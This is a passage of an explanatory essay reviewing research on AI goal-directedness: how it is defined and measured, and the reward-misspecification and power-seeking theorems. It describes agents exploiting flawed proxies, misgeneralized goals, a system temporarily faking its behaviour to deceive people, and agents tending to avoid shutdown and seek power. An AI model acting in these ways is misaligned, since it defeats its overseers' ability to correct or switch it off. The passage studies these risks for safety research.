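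Critics replied that this doesn't follow. Knowing that someone is angry helps you predict whether they will hit you, but anger is a state of the person, not a pattern of hitting, since some angry people never hit anyone and boxers hit people without being angry. Goal-directedness could likewise be something inside a system that causes its behaviour. Shimi accepted that his argument probably failed, but still wanted to treat systems with identical behaviour as equally goal-directed. One critic thought that such cases shouldn't influence the concept, because nobody will ever meet two generally intelligent systems that always act alike but think in completely different ways.

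The disagreement narrowed after that. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi favours the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and desires to a system based on its behaviour and circumstances. He rejects the view that we should avoid attributing any thinking to a system. He also thinks that *checking* whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowledge of its structure, since this may be the only tractable way to find out what it would do in untested situations.

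A commenter objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily adopt any behaviour to deceive people. Shimi answered that it would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, but he wasn't sure that anyone could detect the deception. His definition still holds, because a system's complete behaviour includes what it does after it stops pretending. But observers have seen only part of that behaviour. A planner could act exactly as the table does for a thousand games and then do something else, and only inspecting its program would reveal the difference before then.

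*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* defines an agent as mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate its internals into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. This is close to Carlsmith's clean goal-directedness. The post also keeps the behavioural notion, and compares the two notions to the distinction in computer science between machines that are allowed to guess and machines that are not.

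Suppose a machine reads a string of zeros and ones and checks whether the tenth symbol from the end is a one. If it can guess when it has reached that symbol and then check the guess by counting, it needs 11 internal states. Without guessing, it needs 1,024, because it has to keep track of the last ten symbols. Both versions accept exactly the same strings, so you can't tell from the strings alone which one you have. But the guessing machine is a much shorter description of the behaviour. By the post's definitions, both would therefore count as guessing machines behaviourally, though only one is a guessing machine mechanistically.

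The post conjectures that agents with goal-directed behaviour will also contain an explicit goal and explicit optimisation, at least if the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough. The 2^84 games are a reason to believe this, since an agent would run out of room to store moves long before it had covered every game. But the post leaves open whether a bundle of heuristics could reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments, and how much optimisation such heuristics can store. Carlsmith's picture of humans suggests that they may be able to store quite a lot.

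Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either behaviour or mechanism can establish what a system's goal is. A mouse's behaviour in a maze doesn't show whether it is seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. The scorer has the same ambiguity. Its goal could be to get three in a row or to reach a position with a high stored number, and these goals would lead to different moves only if somebody edited the numbers. Inspecting the mechanism would show which goal the scorer has, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different systems may pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. A system's goal may also depend partly on its environment. A mouse that searches for something yellow may be directed at cheese only because the yellow things in its maze are cheese.

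Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that numerical measures of it show only how well a chosen model fits. That seems too strong for the planner and the small table, because one adapts and the other fails when the buttons are swapped, whichever model an observer prefers. Their argument is more convincing about how precisely we can specify a system's goal than about whether it has one.

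Other researchers have started to combine the two kinds of evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model agent that moves through a grid towards a goal. The researchers compared its moves with optimal ones and trained probes to decode its internal states. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. So the agent contained more than stored responses, at least on this simple task. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

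### When understanding removes the goal

In the section "Our understanding of the behavior" of his post, Shah considers whether having goals depends on the observer. People tend to see a thing as intelligent until they understand how it works. They once attributed rain and wind to gods, and the complexity of nature to a designer. Similarly, a person who can name the weekday of any date seems brilliant until they explain the trick.

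Knowing the mechanism also improves predictions. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. From this, you can predict that it will do badly against tactics that never came up in training, such as standing still to turn invisible. Someone who knew only that it was trying to win would have expected it to cope.

This could undermine the Misspecified Goal argument. If "it is pursuing a goal" is just what people say about any impressive system they don't understand, then the argument makes a confident prediction that an intelligent system will gather power based on ignorance of what it would do. Shah doesn't think anyone would endorse the argument in that form, but he suspects it may rely on this habit of thought. He suggests that people should be much more uncertain in extreme scenarios.

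The two programs in his example give different results on this test. Someone who sees only their moves in the normal game will say that both are trying to win. After reading the table's code, they can predict everything it does from "it plays the stored move", including its failure when the rules change, so they had needed the goal only because they hadn't seen the code. The planner's code contains a procedure for finding winning moves, so reading it gives more reason to predict that the program will win, even under rules that nobody has tried yet. An explanation in terms of goals can therefore still hold when we fully understand a program, and when it does, the argument's prediction doesn't depend on ignorance.

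### Which property carries the danger

Step 4 of the Misspecified Goal argument predicts what a system will do in a new situation, when people notice that something is wrong and try to stop it. Shah cites the saying "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" as the reasoning behind this prediction. Once people have blocked the system's usual way of reaching its outcome, it has to find another. The button swap is a harmless version of this situation, and the planner and the scorer would have got round it just as easily if someone had swapped the buttons to stop them from winning.

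So the danger comes mainly from an agent continuing to pursue an outcome when circumstances change. The small table is persistent too, but it repeats an action, pressing the same button whether or not the button works.

Search itself matters less. The letter-A agent searches but has no reason to resist anyone, and a lookup table too large to build could in principle resist without searching. But search is a very compact way to cope with new situations, so finding it inside a capable system is a warning sign, especially if the score is about outcomes in the world. Not finding it is only slightly reassuring, as messy agents such as people show.

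The outcome-based score determines what the agent persists in pursuing, and its scope determines how much harm that can do. A thermostat also persists, turning the heating on when someone opens a window, but it can do only one thing and responds only to the present temperature. The planner can choose from more moves, but its model of the world doesn't include a power switch. An agent comes into conflict with people when it looks far enough ahead and models enough of the world for their interference to affect its score. Similarly, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that even minor flaws may be a problem in systems that are motivated by long-term outcomes and optimise extremely hard for them, but argues that developers can aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which would tolerate much more error.

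## Can goal-directedness be measured in AI systems?

If a system has a goal, knowing the goal should help you predict what the system will do. Several groups have used this idea, which goes back to Dennett's intentional stance, to measure goal-directedness. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. They call a system goal-directed towards that function to the extent that you could predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises the function.

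### A mouse with two moves

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse smells which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

To predict the mouse's moves from this goal, you also need to know how good the mouse is at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues don't want to assume that it is perfect, so they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, because that policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its success. In the corridor, these are the policies that move towards the cheese with some probability p. The measure uses the p that best predicts the real mouse, and compares that prediction with a coin flip:

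score = average log-probability of the mouse's moves under the best goal-based prediction − their average log-probability under a coin flip

If the mouse always takes the better action, the best p is 1, which predicts every move with certainty, so the first term is ln 1 = 0. The second term is ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.69. If the mouse flips a coin, the best p is ½, the two terms are equal and the score is 0. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, so the score is 0.19.

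The method extends to long sequences of decisions in a Markov decision process. The predicted probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the action's value). Behaviour is random when β = 0 and nearly perfect when β is very large. The score adds up over decisions, and it can't exceed the sum of ln(number of available actions) over those decisions. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence there is that the behaviour is goal-directed rather than random. They also prove that the score is always zero for an outcome the system can't influence, which fits the idea that a goal must concern what the agent's own actions bring about.

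### Why some goals have to be off limits

A mouse that ignores the smell and always goes left gets the cheese half the time, by luck, so its score for the cheese is 0. But you could also say its goal is to go left, and that goal predicts its moves perfectly.

| Mouse | Score for the cheese | Highest score if its goal may also concern its own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
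| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If any goal is allowed, the measure shows only how predictable the mouse is. Any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, including the small table that plays noughts and crosses from stored moves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness relative to chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the system's own actions. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative, for the same reason.

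This is one way to exclude goals like "play the stored moves", as Shah wanted to, but the person doing the measuring decides what to exclude and can exclude too much. If the mouse is looking for a warm spot and nobody thought to include temperature, its score will be misleadingly low. A low score means that the chosen variables provide no evidence of a goal, but the system may still have one.

When the exact utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest goal-directedness score over a class of possible functions. They tested this on a small grid with a cliff, where gusts of wind sometimes push the agent. They enlarged the target area from one square upwards and computed the best policy each time. The score for the actual reward fell as the target grew, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The highest score over all reward functions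 stayed high. The best policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a reward for reaching only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

The score also depends on the situations you observe the system in. If the cheese were always on the left, the mouse that always goes left would score 0.69 for cheese, the same as the mouse that follows its nose. Similarly, the planner and the small table get the same score in normal noughts and crosses, and you would have to include games with swapped buttons to tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

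### Reflexes and random rewards

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with reflexes instead of coin flips. They describe a system as a device if they specify its response to each input, and as an agent if they specify what it optimises. Each description gives the observed behaviour some probability. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

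probability of agent = probability of the behaviour if agent / (probability if agent + probability if device)

The test system moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Its movements could come from a device, which reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move, or from an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about 4 in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about 1 in 1,000. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device would hardly ever have got there.

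One trajectory headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation favoured an agent if the hypotheses included agents that change their minds, and a device if they didn't. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence. They write that whether to call something an agent depends on the observer, including the observer's prior knowledge and computing power.

The two measures can disagree about the same animal. The mouse that follows the smell of cheese gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but "if the smell is on the left, go left" is about as short a description as "it wants the cheese". Orseau and colleagues' measure would therefore presumably give the mouse near-even odds of being an agent rather than a device. They say much the same about the thermostat. AlphaGo's neural network is different, even when it plays without search, because "it wants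 to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

To score how goal-directed a policy is, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take the probability of getting that policy by choosing a reward at random and solving for the best behaviour. They divide this by the probability of choosing the same policy directly at random. Suppose there are two rooms, and in each a mouse can stay or move to the other. This gives four policies, each with a probability of ¼ if you choose directly. If you instead give each room a random reward, the best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. Each room has the higher reward half the time, so "settle in the first room" and "settle in the second room" each have a probability of ½ and a score of 2. The other two policies, always changing rooms and always staying in the starting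 room, are never optimal and score 0.

Nobody can list all the rewards in a larger world, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which of the two methods produced a policy. If the classifier gives probability q that the policy came from a reward, the score is q/(1 − q). They also use sparse rewards, which are nonzero for only a few states or moves. A sparse reward is a simple goal, and an agent often has to look several steps ahead to reach it. Using sparse rewards is another way to exclude contrived goals, since a reward that assigns a separate value to every move could fit almost any behaviour.

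In 10,000 small random worlds, the best way to identify the solved policies was by how rarely they stayed in place, followed by how many other states they could reach. Earlier work had linked both features to seeking power. Xu and Rivera then adapted the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. To imitate dense and sparse rewards, they trained versions of it on all the tokens in each text, on ten random tokens or on one. A classifier using the models' internal activations put the three kinds in the right order, even on a second set of mathematics problems that it hadn't been trained on. This is evidence that a model's activations reflect how it was trained, but much weaker evidence about goals, because nobody has shown that training on one token in each text makes a language model more goal-directed.

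### Can't or won't

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. (Shah is one of the co-authors.) They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

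goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model would average 18 cm if it made full use of its abilities, and the towers it actually builds average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieves 2 cm of the 3 cm improvement over random that its abilities allow. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

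It is difficult to find out what a model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. In the real experiment, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and models could measure them as often as they liked with a noisy ruler. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated what a builder would achieve if it made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In three other tasks, models divided blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disturbances or with heights they had to measure first. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times per task with each of three, four and five blocks.

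Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which tower to build.

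Long conversations could have caused this shortfall by degrading the models' performance. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

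The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly when a tower collapsed halfway through and they could either rebuild it or give up. The score therefore seems to reflect a fairly stable property of a model. But all the tasks involve stacking blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it doesn't, its score is too high.

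### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study that decoded a rough map of a grid from inside a language model, also tested the model's behaviour. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, made optimal moves 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Reflecting or rotating the map made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

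When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A measure that considers only the stated goal would count these detours as lapses, but they may show that the agent was weakly drawn to something else.

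The researchers used a probe to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, the decoded map placed the goal less than two squares from its true position, and 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one, so the agent may often have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of where things were. Some of that 57.9% must be due to chance, though, because with only four possible moves, many wrong moves would be right even on a very inaccurate map.

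The researchers used another probe to look for plans. Using activations from after the model had reasoned about its move, the probe predicted the next step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five steps correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But being able to read a map from the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. When the researchers replaced activations to make the model act as if the agent or the goal were elsewhere, its moves changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once.

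### Preferences nobody trained

All of these experiments on language models start with a goal that the experimenters chose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead inferred goals from behaviour and checked them on new cases. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most agents again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

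Training did not determine what an agent should do with two unfamiliar objects, so it could have wandered about or chosen differently every time. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. They were right 89.7% of the time. The agents therefore chose much as they would if each ranked the objects and pursued the higher-ranked one.

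The ranking often differed from the one that the latest training rewarded. Agents kept some attraction to the colour and shape of their first object after training on a second, even when the two objects had nothing in common. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The inferred goals predicted behaviour in combinations not used to fit them, which is a better test of the idea behind the formal measures than a high score in familiar situations. However, the agents were small networks in small mazes, and the list of possible goals contained only coloured shapes.

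### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective, and they give several counterexamples to MacDermott and colleagues' definition. In the first, the corridor contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. In the third, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

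The relative measure handles all three. If every move leads to the same utility, the goal gives no reason to expect one move over another, so the score is 0. The stone has only one possible action, so its score is ln 1, which is also 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, because in this case there is no evidence to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory deal with agents that lack the ability to reach a goal.

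Their objection that behaviour can't settle exactly what a mouse wants is harder to answer, because you can always add another condition to a goal. The formal measures can compare two versions of a goal where they predict different moves, and an experimenter can create more of those cases by offering the mouse a different cheese. But the measures can't distinguish between goals that predict the same moves in every situation tested. The grid with the cliff shows that even a goal that fits the behaviour well may be narrower than the real one.

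Other agents cause a further problem. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and that depends on what the other expects it to do. You could treat the second mouse as part of the environment, but only if its behaviour stays fixed while you work out what the first should do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if its behaviour changes, the calculations quickly become intractable. None of the measures here solves this problem, which matters for AI systems that deal with people and with each other.

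Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to identify networks' goals from their internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a classifier, which distinguished the tasks no better than chance. They take this to suggest that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it. But Xu and Rivera's classifier and the probes in the grid study used activations rather than weights, so this failure doesn't carry over to those results.

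The measures still depend on the observer. Orseau and colleagues admitted this at the outset, and MacDermott and colleagues list their choice of variables as a limitation. But once the variables, the class of goals and the test situations are fixed, anyone who does the calculation gets the same number. Speed also depends on what you measure it against without being a matter of opinion, but physics has a rule for converting one observer's speeds into another's, and nobody has such a rule for goals. Even Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, though they would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with many agents.

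### What a score says about danger

A high score shows that a system pursues something, but not that its goal is wrong or that it is powerful enough to do harm. The mouse in the corridor gets the maximum score, and a superintelligence that made the same choice equally reliably would get the same score. The size of the score also doesn't reflect what is at stake. A mouse that makes 100 correct turns in a maze can score up to 69, while a system that makes one decision between saving a city and destroying it can't score more than 0.69.

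MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives an agent that always avoids an outcome the same score as one that always seeks it, as the table of mice shows. They mention that they could fix this by adding a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. Everitt and colleagues' formula already gives such agents a negative score, but it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model whose goal is to finish quickly will score low when it is told to measure blocks carefully. A low score on the assigned task could therefore come from an aimless system or from one pursuing a different goal, and the second could be much more dangerous.

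The Misspecified Goal argument also needs the goal to be long-term. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next year only through the state of the world tomorrow, its goal-directedness score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next year's outcome. Signs of a year-long plan can therefore be detected without waiting a year. But a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show whether the system has any longer-term goal, since an agent with goals only for tomorrow can score just as high.

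The measures are better evidence of danger when you choose an outcome that the system shouldn't be steering at all. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of influencing its users' preferences in an unknown direction. You could take the users' later preferences as the target and search for the utility function over them that best predicts the recommendations. A high score would be worrying whichever function you found. But to calculate it, you would need to know how other recommendations would have affected the users, which means experimenting on them or having a very good model of how people change their minds.

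## Is goal-directedness enough to make an agent dangerous?

A chess engine can beat every human player, search many moves ahead and always choose the move with the highest score, with winning as its fixed objective. That objective is slightly wrong if its owner wants an enjoyable game, but the engine does no harm beyond beating her in twenty moves. A thermostat whose sensor hangs above a radiator also has a wrong objective, because it regulates the temperature at the sensor while the rest of the room stays cold.

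Both systems pursue a goal without endangering anyone, so the agent in the Misspecified Goal argument must have something they lack. It may need to be very capable, to plan far ahead, to affect much of the world, to maximize its score, or to be certain that its objective is right. The chess engine arguably meets all of these conditions except affecting much of the world, since its moves change only the board. Experiments and theorems bear on each condition, and some conditions matter less than they seem to.

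### The same wrong reward with a bigger network

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, directly tested how capability affects agents trained on a wrong objective. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward, trained networks of very different sizes on them, and scored the resulting behaviour by the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, at a size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

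In one traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true objective includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the other drivers a little, while agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars drive at 25 metres per second and one car waits to join them. If it merges and everybody slows to 22, the average speed is 22. If it never merges, its commute never ends, but the average speed is 20 × 25/21 = 23.8.

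Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in each environment, and this was the only one where it was negative, although speed and commuting time sound like nearly the same thing. The other environments provide better evidence about *slightly* wrong objectives, since the true reward sometimes fell there even when the correlation was clearly positive.

The kind of error also mattered. Four of the nine proxies only gave something the wrong weight, and the true reward fell with network size for one of them. The other five replaced one measure with another, left something out or monitored only part of the road, and the true reward fell for four of them. This fits the example of Alice's food budget, where halving the weight on nutrition did modest damage and dropping it did unlimited damage. The pattern has exceptions, though. In Riverraid, a wrong weight did no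 harm as the network grew but lowered the true reward when the agent trained for longer.

How bad the outcomes were depends on what you accept as the true reward. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward assumes a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. They count as failures only because they ignored how unpopular early restrictions would be. Many people would prefer the larger agent in both cases.

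The suddenness of the change is more worrying than how large the losses are, because an agent that passes its tests at one size may behave quite differently at the next. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

None of this required an agent that clearly pursued a goal. The large network may have stopped its cars because it was aiming at high average speed, or because it had learned a reaction that happened to produce high average speed. Nobody tested which explanation was right by changing the road. In either case, the error in the objective led to a loss because the network was capable.

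### Damage that people can't undo

Even a correct reward can train a destructive agent. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to hold back. In other runs, where the minimum regrowth rate was zero, the agent again cut down every tree and had no chance to recover.

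The agent learned the same way in both versions, and only the world's ability to recover differed. Reach therefore depends partly on how much of an agent's work other people can reverse. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a flaw in its reward. The designers can correct the reward at once, but the equipment stays broken.

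Turner's remedy limits an agent's impact without correcting its goal. It penalises the agent for changing its own ability to complete other tasks. The agents he trained this way behaved cautiously and still did their main task, even when the other tasks were randomly generated and so contained no information about the true reward.

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports that when the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end. The reward had been correct and the learned goal had matched it perfectly in training, but the agent skilfully pursued the wrong goal. The paper's definition of such failures also requires goal-directed behaviour, which it formalises using Orseau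 and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. CoinRun therefore meets nearly all the conditions of the Misspecified Goal argument, yet the agent only missed a coin, because it could not affect anything outside the game.

### Do most goals favour staying switched on?

An agent that plans far ahead has more reason to acquire instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into theorems. (Shah is one of the co-authors.)

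Suppose a robot can step into a cupboard, where it switches off for good, or through a doorway into a hall. The hall has n spots, and the robot can stay at any of them forever. At every step it receives the reward of the place it is in, even when it is off. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the reward of each place independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. Let g be the discount factor, so that a patient robot has a g close to 1. The robot prefers the doorway if

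(1 − g) × doorway's reward + g × best spot's reward > cupboard's reward

The cupboard's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability of this is the average of the left-hand side. The doorway's reward averages ½, and the highest reward among n spots averages n/(n + 1).

| Discount factor g | Chance of avoiding the cupboard, 3 spots | Chance of avoiding the cupboard, 99 spots |
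|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| towards 1 | 75% | 99% |

A robot whose objective counts only the next step has no bias towards staying on, though it still avoids the cupboard half the time. The bias grows with the weight the objective gives to later steps and with the number of spots.

Turner and colleagues don't assume anything about how likely each reward function is. They take any reward function and consider every way of assigning its values to the states. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, with the states relabelled, then under certain conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many of these assignments as the second. The reason is easiest to see with a robot so patient that the doorway's passing reward no longer counts. If an assignment makes the cupboard best, swapping the cupboard's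 reward with a spot's gives one that makes the hall best.

When an agent maximises its long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal not to stay forever in any particular place, as long as there are enough other places to end up. Shutdown is usually a place where the agent would stay forever. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal for the player not to let a ghost catch it immediately, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's score.

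A state's power here means the best reward an agent can get from that state onward, averaged over possible reward functions and excluding the state's own reward. In the example, the cupboard has a power of ½, and the doorway to a hall with three spots has a power of ¾.

These results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will also gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. They also describe a world in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax the assumption that the agent is optimal. They show that many other ways of making decisions have the same tendency, as long as changing their parameters can redirect their choices.

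### Goals that survive training

Developers don't pick goals at random, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals for which everything the trained agent does in its training situations is optimal. In CoinRun, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

The agent might then face an entirely new situation, where it can shut down but can't return to anything it met in training. We can't tell from its training behaviour how it values the states ahead, so we can swap their rewards as before and every resulting goal still fits the training. If there are n states that a sufficiently patient agent could keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown. That is at least 75% with 3 such states and at least 99% with 99.

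Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal at all.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones.
- The world has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is patient.
- No training state is reachable from the new situation.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumptions that the agent's goal is selected at random from the compatible ones and that the situation is completely new. Shutdown has to be new too, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose developers often switched it off during training. Real networks generalise from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones, which makes some compatible goals far more likely than others. The assumption about negative rewards also matters, because an agent that disliked every spot in the hall would prefer the cupboard. The theorem requires the agent to be patient,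 which supports proposals to build agents with limited planning horizons.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states. The cupboard could be replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the hall has 3 spots, the best state is in Dreamland 1,000 times out of 1,003. So either most agents would willingly go there, in which case the danger has an easy solution, or a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. In the second case, the number of states is little evidence of whether the agent would accept an ordinary shutdown.

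The second answer seems right, and it weakens the theorems. They take the list of states as given, but what matters is how many options differ in ways the agent cares about. A real agent probably does have more of these options if it stays on than if it shuts down. But that is a claim about the agent's goal, and the theorems were supposed to work without any such claim.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by permuting its goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to become a criminal. Krakovna and Kramar have an answer, but only for situations in which training provides no guidance.

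An agent also doesn't pursue everything useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To disempower humanity, an agent would have to object far too weakly to doing so, or want something else so much that it outweighed the objection. He thinks this would take much more than a slight misalignment like valuing green tea a little too highly. Whether his argument holds depends on the type of error. An objective that leaves out people's control over their future gives it a weight of zero, and the omission may look slight to the person who wrote the objective.

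### How much does power explain?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow looks for instrumental subgoals without assuming a reward at every step. He asks what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would do, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), co-authored by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the second, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to preserve options, but that disempowering people need not preserve them. It might even remove some, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

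Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He describes a position by the set of lotteries it offers, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may even accept some risk to reach it.

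But most pairs of positions are harder to compare. In one of Tarsney's examples, here with ten possible outcomes, an agent chooses between two kinds of power. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Or it can raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12.

| Agent | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of favouring one |
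|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (0) and is happy with the rest (1) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Wants one outcome (1) and no other (0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

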